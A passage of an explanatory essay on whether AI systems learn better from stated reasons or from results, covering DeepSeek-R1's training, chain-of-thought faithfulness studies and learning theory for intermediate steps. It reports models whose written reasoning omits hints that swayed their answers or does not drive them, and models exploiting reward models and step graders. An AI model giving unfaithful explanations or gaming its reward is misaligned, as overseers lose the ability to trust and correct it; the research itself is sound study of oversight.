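| After the first written examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 1687 | 72.0 |
| After training on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 1746 | 78.1 |
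| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 83.3 |

The version trained on the first written examples scored nearly 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, a gap that *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to how few examples there were. But DeepSeek trained this version from the original base model, not from R1-Zero, and copying a few thousand pieces of reasoning raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. DeepSeek also went back to the base model for the 800,000 examples, and copying alone brought it level with R1-Zero on AIME. About 600,000 of those examples contained reasoning that had led to correct answers at the previous stage.

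Imitating reasons therefore worked very well here, after results-based training had produced good ones. DeepSeek used the same examples to train smaller models. This doesn't show that explanations written by people from scratch would have worked as well.

R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions, so making the reasoning more conventional may have done lasting harm to its performance. The evidence is weak because several things changed between the two models. DeepSeek tested one of these changes separately, a reward for the proportion of the reasoning written in the intended language. In a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on.

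### How much of the reasoning came from people?

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas R1-Zero, despite the similar name, began with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text, including a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore started more like the original AlphaGo, which learned from people first and then from results.

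The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model already makes occasionally. DeepSeek says that exposure to written reasoning lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which the training then selects and improves. LoGos, a language model trained to play Go, failed to learn the game from reward alone. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model doesn't need a special collection of human reasons, but it is only weak evidence about whether a model could do without human explanations altogether.

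Results-based training also needs results that someone can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. For helpfulness, it trained another model to supply the reward, and found that the reward could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Where it had no reliable signal, DeepSeek went back to examples prepared by human annotators. A person's reasons would be most useful for these tasks, but it is also hardest to find a less expensive substitute for them there.

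Even when the answer is easy to check, the reward does not directly encourage reasoning that is understandable or true. The drift between languages is a mild example of reasoning becoming harder to understand, and DeepSeek had to add a separate reward to stop it. The reasoning can also be false. If a model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out and arrives at the right answer, it earns the same reward as a model that made none, and training strengthens the mistakes along with the rest of the reasoning.

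Rewarding correct answers indirectly discourages some false steps, since false steps usually lead to wrong answers. It doesn't discourage false steps that have no effect on the answer. An evaluator who compares a system's reasons with a person's could object to a false step whatever the answer, but R1-Zero's training had no such check. DeepSeek chose not to have a model grade the individual steps because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

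## The case that a stated reason may not drive the action

Christiano's plan to correct an imitator through its justifications works only if the imitator's actions depend on those justifications, and training doesn't guarantee that they do. An imitator that learns actions and reasons together may become good at both choosing and explaining without either skill affecting the other. A trainer who corrected its explanations would then improve them without changing its actions.

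### Two programs with the same explanation

Suppose two Go programs face the same position, in which White's corner group is alive. Both write "White's corner group is dead", and both then have a 90% chance of playing a cautious move elsewhere, as someone with a comfortable lead might. A trainer changes the sentence to "White's corner group is alive" and lets each program choose again. The first program's chance of playing the cautious move drops to 15%, and it usually attacks instead. The second program's chance drops only to 88%.

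This is the editing test. If j is the original justification and j′ the edited one, the test compares p(m | x, j) with p(m | x, j′). One way to express the difference as a single number is:

dependence = ½ Σ |p(m | x, j) − p(m | x, j′)|

The sum runs over all legal moves. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and 1 if it makes the program play only moves it would never have played before. If attacking is the only alternative to the cautious move, the first program scores 0.75 and the second 0.02.

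A program might also change its move in response to any edit, whatever the new sentence means. The design in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore includes a harmless edit that should not change the answer. In the Go example, the trainer could make such an edit by changing the sentence to "White can't save the corner stones".

Editing a system's reasons corrects its actions only to the extent that the actions depend on those reasons. If the trainer finds the same mistake in 100 similar positions and overwrites the sentence each time, the first program stops making the cautious move in about 75 of them and the second in about 2.

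The second program might use an internal estimate that the group is dead both to write the sentence and to choose the move. The sentence would then be accurate about the cause of the move, even though overwriting it wouldn't change the move. Failing the editing test shows that the text doesn't drive the move, but not that the text is false. The effect of retraining on corrected justifications is harder to predict. Retraining the program to write "alive" might change the estimate, and the move with it. But if the program writes its sentences from one set of internal features and picks its moves from another, retraining would improve only the commentary.

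The log loss helps to explain how training could produce the second program. In reason-first order, the loss has two parts:

−ln p(m, j | x) = −ln p(j | x) − ln p(m | x, j)

The last term rewards predicting the move from the position and the reason together. In records of competent players, the reason nearly always fits the position, so a network that infers from the stones whether the group is dead can predict the move as well as one that gets this from the stated reason. The two networks behave differently only when the reason doesn't fit the position, and the records contain few such cases.

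Training does favour using the stated reason when the position doesn't determine the move. Suppose a player picks one move 70% of the time and another 30%, and the stated reason always reveals which. A network that uses the reason can predict the move with certainty, while one that ignores it has an extra average loss of 0.61. An imitator might therefore learn to follow its stated plans, such as attacking or defending, but ignore its stated facts, such as which groups are dead. According to Arbital's essay, justifications can be expected to expose an error about a fact, mistaking a live group for a dead one.

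### People misreport their own reasons

The reasons people give in the human half of the data may also not be what drove their actions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of its cause because they can't observe the actual cause.

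Suppose an imitator trains on records like these, in which shoppers tend to choose the right-hand pair but typically explain the choice with "this pair is better made". That explanation applies equally well to all four pairs, so it doesn't help predict which one a shopper will take. The imitator has to learn the preference for the right-hand side from the choices alone, and it learns to give the explanation after the fact, as a separate habit. A Go player produces the same kind of record by picking a move because the shape looks familiar, then explaining that it "reduces White's territory".

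Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that such findings don't discredit all verbal reports. The shoppers had to explain a choice they had already made and identify an influence they had never attended to, so they could only guess. Thinking aloud during the task is more reliable, so demonstrators should give their reasons as they choose.

That would reduce invented reasons more than missing ones. A shopper who thought aloud at the table probably wouldn't have mentioned the position of the stockings either, because it never came to mind.

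### Editing a language model's reasoning

Researchers have tested whether a model's actions depend on its stated reasons mostly in language models, whose written reasoning is easy to edit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short at different points, or had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and checked whether the final answer changed.

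One multiple-choice question asked what percentage of the fictional Huhulians own at least four televisions. Since 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the edited sentence.

On other tasks, the reasoning had little effect on the answer. The last column below shows roughly what share of answers changed when a mistake was added to the reasoning, averaged over the places where the mistake could go.

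| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Effect of an added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42 | 43 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96 | 96 | 0.07 |

The model depended least on its reasoning for questions it could already answer without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning affected many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Two further tests suggested that the gains came from the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so extra computing time wasn't enough, and rewording the reasoning made little difference.

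Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models depended less on reasoning the larger they were and the easier the sums. On most tasks, the smallest models weren't the most dependent, probably because they couldn't make good use of written reasoning.

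### Edits with a known right answer

The 2023 results are hard to interpret because a mistake added to the reasoning may or may not imply a different answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written reasoning into a decision. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. If the researchers change an item from true to false, only one total is correct.

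Researchers tested twelve models on four tasks and counted how often the decision followed from the model's own reasoning. They then counted how often it followed both before and after an edit. On three of the tasks, the second figure was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first. In fact-checking, for example, the first figure was about 70% and the second was a little under 50%.

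For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Its figure fell from 83% to 70% in chemistry marking, but from 74% to 16% when it had to predict the output of a short computer program, writing down the value of each variable as it went. After an edit to one of those values, the model could still work out the original output from the program itself, and apparently it usually did. It had no such shortcut in chemistry marking, because it needed the list of marks to calculate the total.

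This is worrying for imitation in Go, where everything in a justification can also be worked out from the board position. A strong network might treat "the corner group is dead" the way Qwen3-235B treated its list of variables, as text it can override using the original problem.

Somov and colleagues also compared edits that put errors into correct reasoning with edits that repaired faulty reasoning. The models generally followed the damaging edits more often than the repairs, though the gap varied between tasks. This matters because correcting a model by editing its reasoning depends on the model following the repairs. One possible explanation is that misreading a problem both produces the faulty reasoning and inclines the model towards a wrong answer, and repairing the text doesn't correct the misreading.

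*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) started a model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a different conclusion, then let the model continue. To pass, the inserted argument had to change the model's reasoning or its answer, and the reasoning and answer had to agree with each other unless the model openly explained a change of mind. Across twelve open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning that supported one answer followed by another answer without explanation, so the failure rate doesn't show that the models ignored half of their reasons.

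Failures were most common in mathematics and code. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding results-based training after supervised training can make a model's answers less faithful to its reasoning, even when accuracy doesn't fall. That complicates the case for learning from results, since a system can improve on the measure its developers reward while its explanations become less useful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which examines models' working on grade-school mathematics, points out that a correct answer doesn't establish that the working before it is valid. The Go model LoGos has likewise produced good moves with wrong explanations.

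### How far to trust the editing test

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning could give misleading results if the model detected the edits and changed its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models detect such edits with very modest accuracy, and are about as good at spotting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own. This makes it less likely that detection explains the results of these experiments.

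The test may also exaggerate how much a model normally relies on its written steps, because a model that finds an edited step may reread the text and adjust its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with changes inside the network. The models followed chains of two to six made-up facts, of the form "the r of X is Y", and wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers ran a second version of each problem in which one step had a different result. They copied the network's internal activity at that step from that run into the original one and checked whether the final answer switched to the one the new result implied.

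For Qwen3-4B, a small model, it did so 76.9% of the time. Editing the text on the same problems changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing gives an upper limit on how much a model relies on its stated steps. The 88.2% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to correct a system by rewriting its reasons, because it measures what happens when the text changes. Someone who wants to know why the system gave its original answer should put more weight on the 76.9% figure.

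The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% on the internal test, falling from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. In this comparison the larger model relied more on its reasoning, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues usually found. The results are compatible if models depend most on written steps when they are capable enough to use them but not to do without them, but two small models on an artificial task are weak evidence for that.

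These editing tests also leave out the strongest commercial systems. Han and colleagues explain that such systems often check that nobody has altered their reasoning, and that inserting text into the conversation instead works poorly because models tend to treat it as coming from the user.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers can also change the problem and check whether the stated reasons mention the change. For example, they might place a note recommending D14 beside a Go board. If the program then plays D14 when it otherwise wouldn't have, but writes only that the move breaks a ladder, its explanation omits the note, which was one of the causes.

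Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put misleading cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the examples' correct answers or an authority figure who appeared to favour an answer. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Results-based training improved these rates modestly at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

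Young then tested twelve open models on 498 questions, in more than 41,000 runs. The share of influential hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than size did. The models mentioned a user's suggested answer only 53.9% of the time, and a hint that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time.

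A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. This supports asking for reasons during the decision, as Ericsson and Simon would recommend for people. A short explanation written for the user afterwards may leave out the reasons a trainer needs.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a model mentioned a hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 points. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ, though a gap of 50 is harder to dismiss.

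An explanation can also leave out one cause and still contain another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that much of the reasoning that fails the hint test, more than half in some models, passes other tests. One of these tests replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning made a difference, whether or not it mentioned the hint. The paper also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given more opportunity to write, up to 90% in some settings, and that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning.

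*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a similar middle case, in which unfaithful reasoning is often more than an excuse made up afterwards. In the Go example, the note might lead the program to examine D14 first. The program could then find that the move does break a ladder, and play it for that reason. Deleting the remark about the ladder would change the move, so the remark passes the editing test, but the explanation as a whole fails the hint test. A trainer could still correct the program by correcting what it wrote about the ladder, but wouldn't learn that the note had led the program to examine D14.

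### Can training make the reason matter?

Having the system write its reason before it chooses the action may not make the reason drive the action. Lanham and colleagues warn that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Asking for more explanation doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment reported in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When the prompt told it to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but a measure of how much its answers needed those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

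Developers can make a system's decision depend on its stated reasoning by restricting what the final stage receives. Somov and colleagues had models pass their reasoning to a separate program that applied the rule and returned the decision. In most cases, this cut the gap between consistency before and after editing to less than 3 points. A Go system could similarly list which groups are dead and let ordinary code calculate the score. Changing the corner group from dead to alive might then turn an estimated five-point lead into a fifteen-point deficit, whatever the network had estimated internally. But code can't turn most Go explanations into moves. For example, White can't decide whether to capture at once or accept the loss just from knowing that "D14 breaks the ladder". The part of the system that chooses the move therefore still needs to see the board, which means it can ignore the explanation.

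A different reply is that written reasons will matter when the task is too hard to do without them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate results and plan, rather than as an account of its own thinking. The algebra problems and the chemistry marking support this, since models depended on their reasoning most where they needed it. However, a task may not stay hard. A network that has to write out a ladder today may learn to recognise it at a glance after more training, as Leela Zero did, and what it writes about ladders would then no longer affect its moves.

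Developers could also directly train a model to make its actions depend on its stated reasons. In the Go example, they would add cases where the justification has changed but the board hasn't, and reward the move that fits the new justification. Somov and colleagues tried this with preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour one. The favoured response followed the edited reasoning, and the other kept the original answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that were consistent both before and after editing rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry marking and from 30% to 37% in predicting program output. In fact-checking it fell from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. Stronger instructions, without any training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

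Making a system's actions depend more on its stated reasons can make it weaker. Suppose a Go program's written judgement of whether groups are alive is wrong 10% of the time, and its internal estimate is wrong 5% of the time. Training it to follow the written judgement doubles the number of moves based on a mistake, though it also lets a trainer fix each mistake by editing a sentence. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often anyone reads the written judgements.

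### The questions that divide the three views

Christiano's expectation of faster learning could be right even if the justifications don't affect what the finished system does, because learning to write "the group is dead" about a position in Go may teach the network to recognise dead groups. The dispute there is over how many fewer examples an imitator needs when it gets the reasons, and whether that saving is worth the effort of collecting them when a system could practise against itself or check its own answers.

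The promise of easier correction is more vulnerable if stated reasons don't drive actions. It depends on whether correcting a reason changes the action in systems capable enough to act well without writing anything, and on how much capability developers would give up to ensure that it does. Supporters of results-based training face a similar question wherever they can't check the outcome and have to rely on the reasoning.

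Both benefits Christiano describes also require people to supply suitable reasons. That depends on whether demonstrators can state their actual reasons as they act, in a form the imitator can learn to reproduce.

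## Why reasons can reduce the number of examples needed

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves. Learning which one the player chose gives an imitator at most log₂ 250, or about 8 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The imitator usually gets less, because it can already partly predict the move. An imitator with a perplexity of 5.4, as in the earlier example, gets about 2.4 bits from the average move.

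A sentence explaining a Go move can carry more information than the move alone. Four words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could hold up to 40 bits, but many of those bits only determine the wording. "D14 breaks the ladder" is useful because it identifies one of 361 points and connects it with a fight on the other side of the board. "A good solid move" could hold just as many bits without giving any information about ladders.

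If a learner has to single out one of N equally likely rules, and each example supplies at most b bits of information, it needs at least log₂ N ÷ b examples. That many may not be enough, and the formula doesn't measure how much calculation the learner would need. Parity, a puzzle about odd and even numbers, shows that a learner can have enough examples to determine the rule and still need a great deal of calculation to find it.

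### Finding ten positions out of twenty

Each example is a row of twenty 0s and 1s. The demonstrator has secretly chosen ten of the twenty positions, and labels each row "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in those positions. The learner has to work out which of the 184,756 possible choices the demonstrator made. This takes about 17.5 bits of information, and each label gives at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 18 labels.

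A learner that can check every choice needs only a few more labels. Each wrong choice gives the right label for exactly half of all possible rows, so each new label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 25 labels, the expected number of wrong choices left is 184,755 ÷ 2²⁵, or about 0.006.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by working through a list like this. Gradient descent makes many small changes, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Parity labels provide almost no information about which direction that is, because a guess with nine of the ten positions right matches the labels 50% of the time, just like a guess with none right. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) explains that the part of the gradient that depends on the secret positions shrinks as the number of possible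 choices grows. For ten positions out of twenty, that part is typically at most about 1/430 the size of the model's own gradients. For 32 out of 64, it is less than a billionth, and small errors in the calculation can obscure it.

Now suppose the demonstrator goes through the secret positions in a fixed order and writes down after each one whether the total so far is odd or even. The total changes only when the next secret position holds a 1, so the learner can find the positions one at a time. It has to check at most 20 candidates at each step, and at most 155 in all ten steps. A learner that has found only the first three positions can already tell whether each of the first three totals is odd or even, so partial success is now visible.

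With the running total, the learner needs about 15 demonstrations to become as certain as it would from 25 labels, or 40% fewer examples. The reduction is less than tenfold, even though each demonstration contains ten bits instead of one, because a wrong position still fits any given step half the time. The running total also reduces the number of possibilities to check by a factor of more than a thousand.

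Algebra can do without the running total altogether. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is secret and 0 if it isn't, and let xᵢ be the value at that position. Each label then gives an equation:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₂₀x₂₀ = label (counting only odd or even)

Slightly more than twenty random rows are usually enough to solve for all twenty unknowns by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of positions, so it is roughly 8,000 here. Showing the steps in this puzzle therefore mainly saves computation, and mainly for learners that can't use the algebra. The algebra also requires every label to be right. If some are wrong, the equations contradict each other, and researchers generally assume that no efficient method exists for solving the puzzle.

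### What a neural network gains from the steps

Kim and Suzuki used a tree of intermediate results instead of a running total. The demonstrator works out whether each pair of secret positions contains an odd number of 1s, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so each result depends on only two earlier values. They proved that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn any such parity in a single update if it trains with teacher forcing.

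The proof requires somewhat more than d² examples for rows of d positions. For 64 positions, that is over 4,000 examples, ignoring constants, whereas solving for the answer with algebra takes about 64. The steps let the network find the answer quickly, but it still needs far more data than the best method that doesn't use them.

They also trained small transformers on 100,000 rows of 64 positions each, 32 of them secret. The model trained on labels alone never did better than chance, while the one trained with teacher forcing solved the puzzle. A third was scored on every step but had to build on its own earlier steps. Its final answers stayed at chance because mistakes in the lower levels of the tree caused errors in the levels above. So the steps helped only when training also stopped early mistakes from spreading. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a related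 result for the parity of all the positions in a row. Its learning guarantee is much better when the training data includes intermediate steps.

A network can keep the benefit of learning from written steps after it stops writing them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues proved in *Learning through Internalization* (2026) that a simplified transformer can learn parity from demonstrations with steps, then learn to answer directly as the trainer removes the steps one by one. Learning to answer directly from the start is computationally hard. This result supports the part of Christiano's procedure in which the system discards its justification.

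However, in experiments where transformers tracked a running count, their accuracy on inputs unlike the training data fell as the trainer removed more steps. A Go imitator trained this way would also produce no written reasons for a trainer to correct.

### When steps save data

In some problems, no amount of computation can make up for intermediate steps missing from the training data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must learn a fixed rule for producing the next symbol in a text. The rule runs T times, adding one symbol each time, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner trains either on prompts and answers alone, or on the symbols in between as well. In both cases, only its answers are graded.

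An example adapted from *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows how including the steps can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the rule continues a hidden sequence of 0s and 1s. Given the first k symbols, it produces the next 100, and the last of these is the answer. Prompts are 1 to 100 symbols long, with every length equally likely.

A learner that sees only the answer learns symbol k + 100, which helps only with prompts of the same length. If it guesses at the lengths it hasn't seen, it needs about 230 examples to reach a 5% error rate. A learner that sees the steps also learns the answer to every shorter prompt, so it needs only about nine examples to reach the same rate.

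The general theorems measure the complexity of a class of rules by its VC dimension, D. This is the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The class of reciting rules has a VC dimension of 1, however long the sequence. If ε is the error rate the learner is allowed, Joshi and colleagues' bounds are roughly:

examples needed with answers only ≈ D · T / ε

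examples needed with steps ≈ D · log T / ε

They also proved that some classes are this hard to learn from answers. With D = 10 and T = 100, a learner that has seen fewer than 500 answers can be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

The difference comes from how many texts the learner has to consider. If it sees the steps, m demonstrations of T steps each show what the rule does with mT pieces of text. If it sees only the answers, the rule could have produced any of about 2ᵀ intermediate texts on the way to each one. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of texts, which grows with log T when the learner sees the steps and with T when it doesn't.

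In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the learner sees the steps, the number of examples needn't grow with the length of the chain, T, at all, though their bound could be very large for complex classes. They also showed that when the learner sees only answers, the number can grow with T at almost any rate, from not at all to linearly, so answers aren't always a poor source of data when chains are long.

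Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved that learning to reproduce whole chains takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning the rule for a single step. Li's method requires far too much computation to be practical. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, matched the result for two-symbol alphabets with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at each step. The vote works because the predictors tend to make mistakes at different steps. Eighteen predictors are enough for chains of 1,000 steps and 99% confidence.

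These theorems assume that each step has one right answer, but people's choices vary. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) covers rules that give each symbol a probability, so a demonstration shows only one random outcome at each step. For such rules, chains are not in general guaranteed to be as easy to learn as single steps. Seeing the steps still helps with some natural rules, such as one that uses a weighted sum of the last d symbols to set the probability of the next. With chains of d² steps, a learner that sees the steps needs about 1/d as many examples as one that doesn't.

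The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms of T and d, and the division by ε that applies to every entry.

| Class of rules | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any list of N rules | at most log N | at most log N |
| Hardest classes with VC dimension D | D · T | D |
| Weighted total of the last d symbols, fixed outcomes | at most d² or d · T, whichever is smaller | d |
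| Weighted total of the last d symbols, random outcomes, d² steps | d² | d |

Steps save computation for the weighted rules too. When outcomes are fixed, each symbol shown reveals whether a weighted total was above or below a threshold, and standard software can find weights that satisfy all these conditions. Joshi and colleagues proved that an efficient way to learn the same rules from answers alone would undermine assumptions that cryptography relies on, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. They considered this computational saving the main advantage of steps for these rules. When someone trains a neural network, savings in computation and in examples can look alike, because a network that can't find the rule will seem to need more examples even when it already has enough.

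### How much a reason tells the learner

According to the top row of the table, steps don't help with a finite list of rules, but that bound doesn't take into account what the steps contain. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) found a better bound by analysing how quickly demonstrations reveal that a rule is wrong. Their approach also suits Go better, because the steps can be any extra information about how the demonstrator reached the answer, including a single remark.

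Take a wrong rule whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Let P be the probability that it gives both the same answer and the same steps as the right rule on a random input. The information in a demonstration is −ln P for whichever of these wrong rules is hardest to tell from the right one. If I is this quantity, N is the number of rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure, the learner needs at most:

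m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I

With answers alone, the bound uses ε instead of I. Since I is never smaller than ε, adding steps can't make the bound worse, provided the right rule is on the list.

In Go, for example, an imitator that never looks for ladder breakers might choose the wrong move in only 1% of positions, but give the wrong move or the wrong reason in 10%, because players think about ladders more often than ladders change their moves. Then I is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With a million candidate rules, all at least as easy to rule out as this one, and a 1% chance of failure, the bound falls from about 1,840 moves without reasons to 175 moves with them.

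The saving depends on how much the reasons reveal about how the player chooses moves. Unrelated reasons don't help at all, while a reason that states the entire rule makes one example enough. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that with fewer than ln(1/δ) / I examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some seriously wrong rule still fits everything the learner has seen.

The formula predicts almost no benefit from showing the running total in the parity puzzle. A wrong choice with nine of the ten positions right can agree with every total except the last, so a demonstration rules it out half the time, no more often than a label does. The formula does not predict the drop from 25 examples to 15 because it assumes every wrong choice is as hard to rule out as the hardest one.

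Altabaa and colleagues also ran simulations in which the learner picked at random from all the rules that fitted its data, so computation wasn't a limit. In one, the rule was a small machine that moved between states as it read ten symbols, then accepted or rejected them. Showing the learner those states reduced the number of examples it needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, and the theory predicted about 600. Showing only the first few states gave most of the benefit. In another simulation, based on weighted totals, the reduction was about fivefold, and the theory predicted sixfold. Because the results varied so widely, no single figure for the value of reasons is likely to apply to Go.

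### What the theorems require

The guarantees for fixed rules assume that every step is correct. If the demonstrator in the parity puzzle miscounts once, a learner that rejects any position that doesn't fit will reject the correct one. Most of these guarantees also assume that each step follows from the prompt and the earlier steps by the same rule. The remark "D14 breaks the ladder" leaves out the fifty or so moves that would prove it, so an imitator must still do a long calculation in one step to write it.

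The learner must also be able to represent the steps. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class of rules that can produce all the right answers but none of the demonstrator's steps. Because every rule in the class gets the steps wrong in every demonstration, training on the steps doesn't help the learner choose a rule, and it would do better to learn only from the answers. An imitator that can't represent what "heavy" means in Go could face a milder version of this problem if it spent much of its training trying to predict the word.

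Correct steps can still make learning hard if they come from different people. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) considered demonstrators who always reach the same answers by different valid steps, each explaining a different part of the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning from just two of them can again become too hard for any efficient method, even if the learner knows who wrote each demonstration. The learner can imitate each demonstrator separately, but it may be unable to tell which one to follow on a new problem.

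In Go, one commentator might explain the fights and another the quiet positions, each in their own terms. The trainer could ask both to use the same terms, or collect explanations in stages and choose whom to ask based on what the imitator has learned so far. Joshi and colleagues proved that a method of the second kind makes learning efficient again, and that the number of explanations it needs from each person doesn't grow as the target error rate shrinks.

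## Experiments with agents in simulated worlds

The theorems about learning from intermediate steps mostly assume that every step in a demonstration is correct. Researchers can satisfy this assumption in a simulated world by using a program as the demonstrator, because they can copy its reasons from its memory. Hu and Clune (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Thought Cloning* that comes close to Christiano's proposal. Their agents learned to reproduce the demonstrator's reasons, which Hu and Clune call thoughts, along with its actions.

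### Narrated demonstrations in a grid world

The agents operated in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms on a 27-by-27 grid, with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors scattered around it. Each agent received a mission in English, such as putting a key next to the blue ball and fetching the green key. It saw only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, and couldn't see through walls or closed doors. It could turn, step forward, pick things up, drop them, and open or close doors. A mission could take hundreds of steps, many of them spent searching.

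BabyAI includes a solver, a hand-written program that can plan a solution to any mission. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's current plan into a phrase such as "open red door to explore", and recorded the phrase alongside the action. They collected a million demonstrations this way. To add noise, they gave each step a 1% chance of being followed by a random thought and one to six random actions, so roughly 3% of the steps were noise.

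The agent has two parts. The upper part reads the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, then writes the next thought. The lower part reads the mission, what the agent has seen and the new thought, then chooses an action. This is reason-first order. If x stands for everything other than the new thought, the training loss at each step is essentially:

loss = −2 ln p(j | x) − ln p(m | x, j)

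The factor of 2 makes mistakes in the thoughts count double. If the agent gives the solver's thought a probability of 0.5 and the solver's action a probability of 0.8, the loss is 1.39 + 0.22, or 1.61.

Hu and Clune compared the Thought Cloning agent with two others. The first learned only to imitate moves, using a network almost identical to the Thought Cloning agent's lower part. The second had both parts but was not trained on thoughts, and its upper part passed the lower part a list of numbers instead of words. If Thought Cloning did better only because its network was bigger, the second agent should have done just as well.

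### Faster learning, and a lead that grew

Hu and Clune trained each type of agent five times and tested it on 512 new missions. The move-only agent needed orders of magnitude more training to match Thought Cloning's early results, and it was still behind at the end.

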